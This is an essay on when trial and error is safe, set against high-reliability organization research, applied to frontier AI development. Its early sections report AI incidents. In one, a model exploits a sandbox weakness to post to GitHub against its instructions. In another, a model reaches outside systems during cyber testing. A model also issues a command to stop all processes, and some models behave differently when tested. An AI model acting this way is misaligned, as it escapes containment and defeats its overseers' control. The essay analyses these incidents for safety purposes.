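# Trial and error in AI development: iterative deployment and organizations that cannot learn from their worst failures

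## Two ways of learning from failure

Trial and error means acting, seeing what fails and correcting the next attempt. Engineers and scientists rely on it almost everywhere. It works as long as each failure leaves somebody able to make the correction, which is doubtful in a few activities. Other failures would teach people something but are too harmful to risk. Air traffic controllers would learn from a collision between two airliners, for example, but the people who run such systems try to work out beforehand what could go wrong and prevent it. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have mostly relied on trial and error. They release a model, watch what happens, and use what they see to make the next one safer. Whether they can keep doing so depends on how bad the worst failure would be, and people in the field disagree about that.

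### Errors that teach and errors that end the activity

Suppose a programmer writes a small program to calculate postage for a shop. On the first run, it charges nothing for a parcel whose weight field is blank. The programmer sees the zero on the screen at once, traces it to one line of code, adds a check and runs the program again. Most programmers work this way, and few expect a new program to work correctly on the first run. The failure took a few minutes to fix, the shop lost no money because it had not yet started using the program, and the programmer will remember to check for blank fields next time.

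Schulman (2021), a scholar of hazardous infrastructure at Mills College, points out that improvement can depend on error. In his examples, species adapt through mutations, which arise as copying errors in DNA, and scientists come to believe a hypothesis after trying and failing to show that it is false.

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a set distance apart. If they took the same approach to finding the smallest safe distance, shrinking it a little each week until two aircraft collided, they would get a precise answer, but hundreds of people would die. They might also get no second attempt, because the public and the regulator would probably not let them carry on. Schulman lists other events that operators of hazardous systems treat as things that must not happen, including a radiation leak from a nuclear plant, a long blackout across a high-voltage grid, and dangerous bacteria in a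 big city's water.

A high-reliability organization, or HRO, is researchers' term for an organization that runs a hazardous technology and almost never has a serious failure. Todd La Porte, a political scientist, Gene Rochlin, who had trained as a physicist, and Karlene Roberts, a professor of organizational behaviour, began the research at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that disasters such as the one at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984 had drawn their attention to organizational causes, but that they chose to study organizations that could have failed in that way and had not. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) described three of them: air traffic control, the Pacific Gas and Electric Company's management of its power grid, and flight operations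 on US Navy aircraft carriers. In *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, the sociologist Mathilde Bourrier (2011) reports that the group had found no discussion in earlier work of organizations for which one error could destroy a whole industry, and that the dominant view at the time was that such organizations were bound to fail sooner or later. La Porte and Paula Consolini later called the way these organizations work "trials without errors".

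According to Bourrier, Rochlin came to think the name "high-reliability organization" (HRO) was unfortunate because it suggests that an organization has met a fixed standard, and he thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better. Roberts concedes that the field's many contributors have never agreed on a definition, and she finds it disconcerting that the acronym has become a marketing label. Rochlin did list criteria in 1993, and one of them is the reason to discuss HROs in connection with AI. It says that the organization is reluctant to learn its primary task by trial and error, for fear that it will have no chance to try again after the first error.

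This reluctance to use trial and error applies only to the primary task. No two aircraft carriers are quite alike, and Rochlin and colleagues found that crews have to learn by trial and error even how to position aircraft properly on a particular deck. They also described the Navy's written flight procedures as a "book of historical errors", a record of actions that had ended badly for earlier crews. A crew can therefore use trial and error for tasks where a mistake wastes a little time, while refusing to use it when a mistake could destroy the ship.

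### The stages of a model's life

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. "Frontier" is now also a legal term. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company manages catastrophic risks, takes its definition of a frontier model from a Californian statute and adds the European Union's category of "general-purpose models with systemic risk". Frontier models are large computer programs whose behaviour comes from an enormous set of numbers, called weights, which engineers adjust by automatic training rather than writing the behaviour line by line. Developers therefore find out much of what a model can do, and much of what it does wrong, by trying it.

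In pre-training, the first stage, engineers run the model over a vast amount of text and other data and adjust its weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. At this point the model does little except produce text when prompted, so not much can go wrong outside the company unless someone steals its files.

Post-training then turns this raw predictor into something useful. It accounts for a growing share of recent progress, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news report on an international scientific review. The most important part here is reinforcement learning. Engineers set the model tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, a person or an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more frequent. This is automated trial and error over an immense number of attempts. Nearly all the errors are harmless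 because the attempts take place in a sandbox, a computer environment closed off from everything else. But a model learning practical work needs tools to run commands and edit files, and some tasks require a network connection. Preventing harm then depends a good deal on whether the sandbox contains the model's actions.

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's abilities or behaviour before anyone puts it to use. Some evaluations consist of questions; others give the model a practical job, such as breaking into a test computer. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of companies' safety rules by a research organization that tests models, shows that developers typically also plan evaluations during training and after deployment. Some results have consequences because companies set capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which the developer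 must have specified safeguards in place.

The next stage is internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model in its own work before or without releasing it publicly. Staff may have it write code, run experiments or work on mathematical problems. In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI gave a limited number of its staff access to a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company suspended access after seeing failures that its existing evaluations had not caught, and later restored it with new safeguards.

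In a limited release, the developer gives access to a chosen group outside the company, such as trusted customers or security researchers. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* mentions an even narrower option for dangerous models, which is to release tools the AI has developed and keep the AI itself inside the company. A general release opens the model to anyone, usually through a website or a programming interface. The model still runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can alter it or switch it off. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall those copies.

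### Where an error can first get out

The errors of a model with tools can matter before release, because the model can affect the outside world before anyone outside the developer has access to it. Some other harms, such as misuse by fraudsters, require outside access and so begin only at release.

OpenAI describes a mild instance involving the same long-running model. Staff were evaluating it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest's rules ask entrants to submit on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's rules. Earlier models had given up in the same position, but this one kept trying for about an hour until it found a weakness in the sandbox, then submitted its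 work to GitHub.

A more serious case came to light that summer. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity testing. The target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In both cases the error affected outside systems during evaluation, but the same thing could happen during reinforcement learning. The risk therefore begins as soon as a developer gives a model tools inside a sandbox with a hole in it, which can be months before release.

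Developers' own rules partly recognize this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for severe risks, requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the High threshold. At the next threshold, Critical, it requires them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company was strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment "across all stages of the training process". eWeek reported that OpenAI had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Internal use is still only partly covered. The processes in the Frontier Governance Framework apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model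 getting round oversight.

### Iterative deployment, survivable errors and near misses

Iterative deployment means releasing successive AI models, often to widening groups of users, and using what the developer learns to make the next one safer. OpenAI has made this a stated principle. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company at first withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear of malicious uses, but changed course as it came to see progress in AI as continuous, which means developers can learn something about each system from the one before.

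A survivable error is a failure that leaves the people and institutions affected able to recover, learn and try again. Whether an error is survivable depends on who is supposed to survive it as well as on the size of the damage. A mid-air collision kills the passengers, and the control centre that allowed it may not survive as an institution, but aviation as a whole has recovered from many crashes and learned from them. OpenAI puts the possible harms from AI on a scale that runs from effects on one person, through painful setbacks for humanity, to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving", after which nobody would be left who is able to apply the lesson.

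A near miss is an event that could have ended in serious harm but did not. One small incident at OpenAI resembles a near miss, although the company rated it low in severity. To test a new monitoring system, staff replayed situations in which the long-running model had misbehaved earlier. In one replay, with many of its processes stuck, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out and never took effect. According to OpenAI, the new safeguards failed to catch it, so they played no part in preventing harm. People can learn from near misses without suffering a disaster, provided that someone notices them.

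Iteration of this kind is safe under five conditions:

1. The harm is bounded, so that even a bad failure stays within what the people and institutions affected can recover from.
2. Someone finds the failure quickly, before it has spread or repeated itself many times.
3. Investigators can trace the failure to a cause.
4. The harm is reversible, which means that those responsible can undo it or make it good.
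5. The lesson carries over to the next system.

The GitHub submission illustrates how they apply. The harm was trivial, OpenAI noticed and closed the submission quickly, and the cause was fairly clear. The model had two conflicting instructions and was persistent enough to get past the obstacle. But closing the submission did not fully reverse its effects, because other contestants had already seen the method. Six successive record entries cite the withdrawn submission, including one by a rival company's model. This did no damage because the method was a faster way to train a small language model, but if it had been something dangerous, closing the page would have come too late. It is harder to judge whether the lesson carries over. OpenAI found that improving the model on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use, but that evidence concerns one model and its own successor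 versions. More generally, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

### The question

Which errors of AI developers are survivable, and how would anyone know beforehand?

A leaked contest entry clearly falls on one side, and a catastrophe that ended human control over the future would clearly fall on the other. Most of the difficulty is in classifying the cases between them, and in doing so beforehand. Operators of HROs have an advantage here, since they understand their systems from physical principles and long experience. Schulman describes controllers who close a sector of airspace, and nuclear operators who shut down a reactor, because conditions have moved outside what anyone has analysed. They can do that because they know where the analysed region ends.

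AI developers mostly lack such a map. They have evaluations, but OpenAI accepts that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a news-agency release on the same international review, reports that some models can now distinguish a test from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly. This evaluation awareness, as researchers call it, has no obvious counterpart in a reactor, and it can make good behaviour in a test a poor guide to behaviour afterwards.

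The tests also do not always give a definite answer about ability. On 7 August 2026, after internal evaluations of its upcoming model Astra, OpenAI announced only that it "cannot rule out" Critical abilities in cyberattack. Without waiting for more certainty or for an error, the company paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements and slowed the model's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

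## Field studies of organizations that cannot afford their worst failure

When OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026, it acted on a danger that its tests had neither confirmed nor ruled out. Air traffic controllers and aircraft carrier crews have much more practice at this than most companies do, and the Berkeley researchers spent several years studying how they do it.

### The Berkeley project

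The project started two or three years after the sociologist Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow thought the design of certain technologies made serious accidents inevitable. These technologies are complex, so their parts affect one another in ways nobody foresees, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. According to Bourrier, Perrow and La Porte had both sat on a commission that President Carter requested after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. La Porte had also flown attack aircraft for the US Marine Corps.

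His group noticed that some hazardous organizations did far better than Perrow's theory predicted and decided to watch them at work. The researchers also disagreed with the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who defended trial and error as the best way to manage risk.

Roberts recalls that the work began with a one-day workshop aboard the carrier USS Carl Vinson, where managers from all three organizations concluded that they faced the same problems. Over the next three years, three senior researchers followed the Vinson and a second carrier, USS Enterprise, through training and across the Pacific, going to sea for five to ten days at a time. One might work on the flight deck while another watched the bridge and a third learned from the ship's tower how crews launch and recover aircraft. They typed up their notes every few hours when the pace allowed. They had begun with interviews and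 surveys, but Roberts explains that they knew too little about what was going on for a questionnaire to be useful.

*High-reliability organizations invest in resilience* (Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods, 2022) explains that the group judged an organization's performance by its failures relative to the amount of work it did. For air traffic control, this was collisions relative to the number of aircraft movements, and for a power grid, outages relative to hours of service.

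The most detailed figures come from the carriers' arresting gear, the cables that stop an aircraft as it lands. Four engines in separate compartments control the cables, and a separate team sets each engine by hand for the weight of the incoming aircraft. A setting that is too heavy can tear out the tailhook, and one that is too light can let the aircraft roll off the end of the deck into the sea. Rochlin and colleagues report eight to ten thousand landings in a typical deployment of six to eight months, which means thirty to forty thousand settings. They were aboard the Enterprise in April 1987 for its 250,000th landing. After about a million settings, the ship had no record of a wrong one that had caused the loss of an aircraft.

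Experienced chiefs estimated that perhaps six or seven errors serious enough to do that had occurred across the whole US fleet in twenty years. Rochlin and colleagues calculated a rate of about one in a million settings, which they compared to the probability of a mid-air collision on a US commercial flight. Crews kept the rate this low mainly by listening. As many as a dozen people around the ship monitor the same circuit during a landing, and two separate stations repeat the settings aloud. The talk sounds like chatter to a visitor, but experienced crew members react almost at once to anything that does not fit the routine.

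The fleet-wide estimate is better evidence than the clean record of either ship. If the chance of a serious error is one in a million per setting, a ship of average reliability has a 37 per cent chance of making a million settings without one, as the Enterprise did. By the same arithmetic, an average ship would match the Vinson's record, which was no reportable incident that anyone could recall in its first 70,000 landings, about three times in four. The fleet figure rests on people's memories, though, because a wrong setting that somebody corrects in time is not a reportable incident and nobody writes it down.

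### Trials without errors

In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), La Porte and Consolini used these field studies to challenge the assumption, common among organization theorists, that organizations improve by trial and error. Trial and error is a sensible way to learn if people can bear or reverse the consequences of an error, and if the lesson is worth more than the harm the error does. A shop that tries opening on Sundays and loses money for a month meets both conditions.

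People who run a nuclear reactor or a busy airspace cannot assume either. Rochlin's 1993 criteria, which Roberts reprints, help explain why. The organization must stay reliable to be allowed to keep operating. The public also expects full service, so the organization cannot easily make itself safer by doing less, and outsiders notice and criticize any decline in reliability or service almost immediately. Its first serious error could therefore be its last, either because the error destroys the people and equipment it needs to try again or because the public and regulators withdraw their permission. Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, emphasizes permission, arguing that in the original meaning of the term, an organization becomes an HRO only when society requires it to operate without failure.

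These organizations still have to act thousands of times a month. Every carrier landing is a trial, in the sense that it might go wrong. La Porte and Consolini's phrase "trials without errors" describes continuing the trials while trying to prevent the first serious failure, because its lesson may come too late to use.

They thought this left decision-makers with a three-part problem. Where knowledge allows, operators should calculate the right action in advance, as the arresting-gear teams do when they look up an aircraft's weight. Where they can't calculate it, they have to use judgement, adjust a little at a time and watch the results closely. Carrier officers plan the next day's flights this way, arguing for hours over the telephone about fuel, maintenance, weapons and training. All the while, everyone has to watch for the small lapse or surprise that could cascade into an unrecoverable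 failure. Rochlin and colleagues found that the most junior sailor on the flight deck has the authority to stop flight operations without asking anybody, and in the right circumstances a duty to do so. A sailor who turns out to be wrong may face criticism but no punishment, and one who is right often gets public praise.

The middle part of this is ordinary trial and error, limited to decisions where an error stays small. The approach depends on somebody knowing which decisions those are.

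Their phrase also fits carriers less well than reactors. If the chiefs' estimate is right, the fleet made six or seven of the errors that crews most feared, and the Navy kept flying. Losing an aircraft can kill its crew and end a commander's career, but it does not end carrier aviation, so the Navy as a whole could learn from failures that no single ship was willing to risk.

### How crews used small errors

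An aircraft carrier coming out of the shipyard goes through training the Navy calls a workup. The crew spends many weeks handling aircraft one at a time, then many more with gradually increasing numbers on deck. Safety limits stay fixed throughout, and the crew tries to become faster and more efficient within them. Mistakes come early, when there is little on deck to hit. Rochlin and colleagues saw the Navy cut one workup short by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish its training during a demanding exercise at sea, with visibly higher risks to people and equipment.

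The crew can make some errors without harm on a model. The officers who position aircraft plan their moves on a miniature deck. One of the researchers tried this and jammed the model so badly that, on the real ship, the crew would have had to push an aircraft over the side.

Crews also hold debriefings after operations and revise their procedures when something has gone wrong. The Navy usually changes a procedure only after some unit has tried the new method in the field and documented an improvement. Lessons spread between ships largely through "sea stories" told by officers and senior sailors who move from one ship to another. Dekker and colleagues write that people in these organizations were unusually willing to report errors and potential failures, and that their superiors rewarded them for it. The psychologist Karl Weick, who had joined the Berkeley group early on, and his colleagues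 later added that such people tend to treat a lapse in one place as a hint of weakness elsewhere, where others would fix only the one fault.

Carrier crews lose some of what they learn. Nearly the whole crew turns over about every forty months, and Rochlin and colleagues concede that individual improvements often disappear before anyone consolidates them. Corrections to the arresting gear, for example, are near misses that nobody records. A count would show whether the listeners were catching ten wrong settings a year or a thousand, but only people who will soon leave the ship remember them. Rochlin and colleagues nevertheless thought that the turnover did more good than harm, because constant retraining kept the crew from becoming complacent.

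Small errors are also informative about large accidents only if both involve the same kinds of events. Dekker and colleagues, drawing on the safety researcher René Amalberti, say that this holds in moderately safe activities such as the chemical industry and charter flying, where the events in incident reports also occur in real accidents. Scheduled airline flying is already so safe that its remaining accidents tend to emerge from combinations of normal events, with no single broken part. Counting small failures then gives less warning of a big one, and an organization that has learned all it can from its small errors may still be exposed to its worst failure.

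### Substitutes for experience

In *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability* (1987), Weick observed that people usually become competent through experience, but operators who must never have a certain kind of accident will have no experience of it. He proposed simulation, stories and imagination as substitutes. Operators can make a fatal mistake in a simulator and see where it leads, learn from stories of other crews' mistakes, and imagine failures that nobody has had yet.

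PSNet's *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (2019) summarizes Weick's article for people who work on patient safety. According to the summary, the article's broader proposal is that organizations must become more complex on the human side to match the complexity of their technology. Weick recommended better communication, sensible delegation of responsibility, and praise for reliability, which is easy to forget when a good day is one when nothing goes wrong.

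All three substitutes depend on someone's understanding of the real system. People learn the right lessons from a simulator only if its designers know how the real equipment would behave in conditions they may never have seen. In the 1980s, the officers who guide pilots onto a carrier were starting to train on simulators. Rochlin and colleagues thought this helped but could not replace experience where the job depended on judging by eye. Stories help if the next danger resembles an old one. Imagination is the least constrained of the three and the hardest to check, because nobody can tell a far-fetched scenario from an overlooked one until something like it happens.

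Emery Roe and Paul Schulman, who studied the managers of California's electricity grid, sorted events into three kinds. In Roberts's summary of their work, a precluded event, such as a release of radioactive material, must never happen. An avoided event, such as a foreseeable operating error, is one that operators should prevent. An inevitable event, such as a power cut, will happen from time to time, so operators concentrate on recovering quickly. Roe and Schulman argue that most research on HROs has looked only at precluded events.

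A single organization can face failures that call for different approaches. Grid managers accept that some customers will lose power this winter, and they practise restoring it, but Schulman lists a long blackout across the whole high-voltage system among the events that must not happen. Trial and error suits local power cuts well because each one is survivable, there will be others, and crews get better at repairs. For a system-wide blackout, managers depend on anticipation.

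Someone has to decide beforehand which events an organization must never allow and which it can tolerate, and that decision is only partly technical. Roe and Schulman say that regulation and the public's dread of particular hazards shape how these organizations work, and that researchers have neglected both.

### Choosing cases for their success

Bourrier acknowledges that the Berkeley group picked its cases because they were already succeeding. The researchers decided at the start which organizations counted as high reliability organizations (HROs) and never meant to draw and test a large sample. Roberts concedes that in most work in the field, researchers still select cases by the outcome they want to explain.

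This limits what the studies can show. If every successful organization in the group uses redundancy, constant training and open reporting, that is some reason to think these habits are necessary for success. It is not evidence that they are sufficient, because organizations that suffered disasters may have had them too, and nobody in the project checked. According to Dekker and colleagues, La Porte took the view in 1996 that the traits might be necessary but not sufficient, and that other organizations could not simply adopt them.

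Even the case that these habits are necessary is weaker than it appears, because some of them may be accidents of history. Roberts admits that the researchers knew little about the past of the organizations they watched, and illustrates the danger with a story she calls apocryphal. On the eve of the Second World War, an officer inspecting an artillery crew noticed that one man stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched whenever the gun fired. Nobody could tell him why until a veteran of the previous war explained that the man was holding the horses, which the crew no longer had.

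The group also studied parts of organizations, and a reliable part can coexist with a bad failure elsewhere in the same organization. On aircraft carriers, the group described flight operations, which are separate from navigation. Around the time of the study, the Enterprise, one of the two ships on which the group based its account of reliability, ran aground on Bishop Rock off San Diego. Rochlin and colleagues suggest that the cause may partly have been a difficult exercise that combined elements of two usually separate exercises. The group also admired the Pacific Gas and Electric Company's grid management and later its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, and years afterwards one of the company's gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, California.

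Perrow's more personal complaint was that the researchers had "gone native" and become too close to the people they studied to judge them objectively. Bourrier does not endorse the charge, but she says that little is known about how the group arranged its fieldwork and that this may have contributed to later misunderstandings.

### Sagan's challenge and the reply

The political scientist Scott Sagan made the best-known attack on the Berkeley view in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of how the United States handled its nuclear weapons. The book opens by contrasting the Berkeley group's theory, which Sagan called optimistic, with Perrow's, which he called pessimistic. The arsenal looked like a good case for the optimists because it was very dangerous, yet disciplined crews ran it with many layers of backup and it had never produced an accidental nuclear explosion or an accidental war.

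Sagan changed his mind as he worked through the records. Lecture slides from UNESP, a Brazilian university, list his initial beliefs, including that a serious nuclear accident was a remote possibility, that redundancy adequately protected complex systems, and that organizations learned by trial and error. He came to think that the United States had experienced accidents and near-accidents that avoided catastrophe only by chance.

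One of his cases is the 1968 crash at Thule in Greenland, where a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs came down on the sea ice near an American base with an early-warning radar. The bomber was there to watch the radar, so that commanders would know whether a loss of contact meant a Soviet attack or a broken line. If it had crashed into the base, or if one of its bombs had exploded, the commanders would have lost both the radar and the aircraft meant to explain the loss, and they might well have concluded that an attack had begun. The backup added a danger that the radar did not have by itself. The carriers' arresting gear avoids this problem because its four engines are in separate compartments with separate teams, so a mistake in one cannot cause a mistake in the others.

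Sagan gave four reasons for being even more pessimistic than Perrow. Strict discipline can lead people to protect their unit and keep quiet. Groups inside an organization have conflicting interests. Organizations struggle to learn from their failures, partly because an honest account would embarrass someone. And safety is hard to measure. The first reason contradicts the Berkeley researchers, who counted the Navy's codes of conduct and shared culture among the things that made the carriers safe.

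La Porte replied in 1994 that there was no contest to settle. According to Bourrier, La Porte saw his group's research as a continuation of Perrow's, but Perrow would not accept it as one. La Porte's defence was essentially that the group had made a narrower claim than the one Sagan attacked. It had observed that some organizations had fewer accidents than Perrow's theory predicted and had asked how, but had not claimed that good management could abolish accidents. Perrow and Sagan worked from documents, many written after something had gone wrong, while the Berkeley group mostly observed ordinary operations.

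The reply is correct on the narrow point. Sagan's archival evidence does not show that carrier crews are bad at landing aircraft, and observations of flight decks do not show that nuclear commanders were more than lucky. But Sagan was right that a clean record proves much less than it seems to, and simple arithmetic shows how much less.

Suppose an activity carries the same small chance of disaster, p, each time, and people have done it n times without one. The chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn), which falls to 5 per cent when pn reaches about 3. A clean run of n trials therefore rules out, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, only values of p above about 3/n. For the Vinson's 70,000 landings, this excludes a risk above about one in 23,000 per landing, which is a useful limit. For the 48 years from 1945 to the publication of Sagan's book, it excludes only a risk of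 accidental nuclear explosion above about 6 per cent a year. A risk of 1 per cent a year would be consistent with the same record, and would make an explosion more likely than not within seventy years.

The Berkeley evidence is therefore strongest where there were very many trials and a few failures that the Navy survived. For a disaster that has never occurred, observers have to rely on near misses such as the Thule crash, which can be read as a sign that the defences held or that they nearly failed. Psychologists have run experiments on which reading people tend to favour.

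A third group of critics, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) at MIT and Purdue University, faulted both camps, partly for confusing reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification says, but whether it is safe depends on how it interacts with everything around it. Dekker and colleagues draw a similar distinction. As a small example, the OpenAI model that submitted its contest entry to GitHub caused trouble because it was extremely reliable at finishing its task.

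### What the operators knew

The organizations in the Berkeley studies understood their technology almost completely. An arresting-gear team knows the weight of the incoming aircraft, and engineers have worked out what the machinery will do at each setting. Air traffic controllers know how fast airliners fly and how they turn. Rochlin and colleagues describe the standard five-mile gap between aircraft as deliberately generous, and note that air traffic control's equipment and staff changed slowly.

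Rochlin and colleagues doubted that any one person in the Navy was familiar with all the tasks involved in flying aircraft from a carrier, let alone with how they fitted together. But each crew member knew the hazard at their own station and what normal sounded like, so a dozen people who were only half listening could catch a wrong number.

They were cautious about new technology for the same reason. Sailors logged readings from sophisticated radar with grease pencils and checked the arresting cable indicators by hand. The Navy wanted new technology where it clearly improved reliability and effectiveness, and resisted it otherwise. Dekker and colleagues add that using old methods alongside new ones kept operators in practice and let some of these organizations carry on without electricity.

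This knowledge had taken decades to acquire, and much of it came from errors that a mature organization would no longer risk. Roberts points out that in the 1930s, air traffic staff tracked flights with blackboards, maps and boat-shaped weights, and had no direct radio link to the aircraft. When jets and angled decks arrived on carriers after the Second World War, there were no manuals for fitting them into existing routines, and crews could practise only at sea. Rochlin and colleagues expected the Soviet Navy, which was then fitting out its first large nuclear carrier, to need several workups of two or three years each to approach Western performance. They wrote that some people would die in the process unless the Soviets were remarkably lucky. The Berkeley group's cases show much more about how organizations stay safe with a technology they have mastered than about how to master one safely.

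An organization without that knowledge cannot match the HROs simply by adopting their habits. La Porte and Consolini's problem has three parts, and each becomes harder. The organization can calculate less in advance. It also has more trouble watching for small errors that might cascade, because an observer who does not know the paths to disaster cannot tell a warning from a harmless quirk. The third part is adjusting by trial and error, which an irreversible failure rules out.

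Frontier AI developers are closer to this position than to the carriers', though they can copy some of the carriers' habits. OpenAI's staff replayed the situations in which their long-running model had misbehaved, which is much like what the deck officers do with their miniature aircraft. Developers can also reward people who report problems and let junior staff stop a run. But a developer often replaces its most capable model within months, long before anyone knows it as well as a chief petty officer knows an arresting engine.

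The wide margin in air traffic control also carries over to AI. The five-mile gap between planes protects passengers even when a controller misjudges something, and the AI equivalent is to limit what a model can reach. Engineers can set such a limit without understanding the model, as long as they understand the barrier. They understand sandboxes far better than neural networks, although OpenAI's engineers still misjudged their sandbox in the tests that ended at Hugging Face.

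## Theories of when trial and error is safe

La Porte and Consolini accepted trial and error for ordinary problems. They disagreed with other scholars about what to do when an error might be too big to correct, and that argument led several people to state the conditions under which trial and error is safe.

### Small steps and quick repairs

*The Science of "Muddling" Through* (Lindblom, 1959), by the Yale political economist Charles Lindblom, is the classic defence of trial and error in government. Lindblom uses the example of an official making policy on inflation. He proposes that the official aim for level prices, keep a few other goals in mind and disregard most of the rest. The official then considers a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, tries one and expects to adjust it later. A more thorough official would rank every value that matters, from full employment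 to the protection of small savings, and compare every possible policy, including the abolition of all prices and markets, but this would take far more information than anyone has.

Small steps help because officials can predict their effects better and correct mistakes sooner. An official who raises a tax by one percentage point can look at the effects of earlier increases, whereas nobody has seen a modern country abolish prices. If the tax rise turns out badly, the official can reverse it the next year. Lindblom didn't think people had to know they were using this method. According to Morone and Woodhouse's *Averting Catastrophe* (1988), he thought policies improve as long as different groups pursue their own interests, because each group pushes back against the errors that hurt it.

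The argument depends on small changes having small consequences. That is usually true of taxes, but it would not be true if a laboratory changed an experiment slightly and released a few bacteria that could spread by themselves.

### Wildavsky's case against preventing everything

Aaron Wildavsky applied this way of thinking to dangerous technology. Four days after the Three Mile Island accident of 28 March 1979, he wrote a letter to the journal *American Scientist* opposing the demand that nuclear power be free of error. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) argues that people who must know how something will turn out before they do it can never do anything new, and that the steam engine would not have met that requirement. First models are rarely reliable, and later ones are safer because people found the faults in the early ones. With fewer trials, people find fewer faults, and more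 of them remain in the technology still in use.

He developed this into a general theory in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which contrasts two strategies. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage. Resilience means coping with dangers after they appear and recovering from them. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, gives two examples from medicine. A rule that forbids a drug until its maker has shown it to be safe is anticipation, and an industry that can quickly develop a drug for a new disease is resilience.

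Wildavsky argues that too much anticipation makes people less safe. He reasons that people can imagine far more dangers than will ever occur, so most predictions are wrong. Every precaution still costs money that would otherwise have helped people deal with whatever does happen. In his 1979 letter, he argued that high costs also drive out small companies, leaving a few large organizations that all do things the same way. If they have all overlooked the same danger, everyone meets it at once, and the response is likely to be late and uniform.

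In the book he summed up the part about money as "Richer is safer and poorer is sicker", and compared two earthquakes. The one in Los Angeles in 1971 killed few people, while a slightly weaker one in Managua, Nicaragua, the next year killed tens of thousands by his account. Most estimates for Managua are lower, at roughly 4,000 to 11,000, but that is still far more than died in Los Angeles. The comparison is weaker evidence for resilience than he suggests, because California had adopted rules for earthquake-resistant buildings after earlier disasters. Part of the city's safety therefore came from anticipation, which earlier Californians had learned by trial and error.

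Wildavsky also drew on the ecologist C. S. Holling, who found that populations living in a stable climate were less able to survive a sudden extreme than populations used to constant disturbance. From this he inferred that a society that prevents every small shock may lose the ability to deal with a big one. The inference is plausible for skills, such as those that electricity crews practise on local power cuts, but it is harder to apply to a shock that nobody would survive even with practice.

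Wildavsky accepted some anticipation. In the 1979 letter, he wanted people to guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils and deal with the others as they came. He also said he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy industry, because a country that relies on one source has nothing to fall back on. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) say that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover, but could go on reacting to the rest.

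Wildavsky and the Berkeley group agreed that some dangers call for prevention, but they disagreed about how common these are and who has to make the case. Wildavsky thought that resilience was usually the better strategy, and he wanted the advocates of a precaution to show that the danger was real. La Porte thought the organizations he studied had already met that test, since dangers such as a collision between two airliners were well known. The case is harder when a danger would be unrecoverable if it existed, but nobody can yet show that it does.

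### Precautions first, then trial and error

Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse had both worked for Lindblom at Yale, and Wildavsky encouraged them when their book was in difficulty. They asked why civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States despite several close calls. They studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, gene splicing, ozone depletion and global warming, and began with the common assumption that the government had done its job badly.

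Morone and Woodhouse were most surprised by pesticides, where they found a century of fairly effective correction although they had expected slow feedback and severe harm to make trial and error useless. Soon after farmers began spraying in the 1870s, beekeepers noticed that their bees were dying. Researchers put a net over a tree and its bees, sprayed the tree as usual and found that most of the bees died. By the 1890s, advisers were telling farmers to wait until the blossom was over before spraying, and orchard owners quickly did so. Other errors took much longer to show. Arsenic built up in the soil of some orchards for decades until, by the 1920s, new trees would hardly grow, and persuasive evidence of harm from the insecticide DDT took about twenty-five years to emerge. Morone and Woodhouse concluded that the delays had slowed learning without preventing it. They also admitted that the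 environment had been more forgiving than anybody could reasonably have expected, so part of the success was luck.

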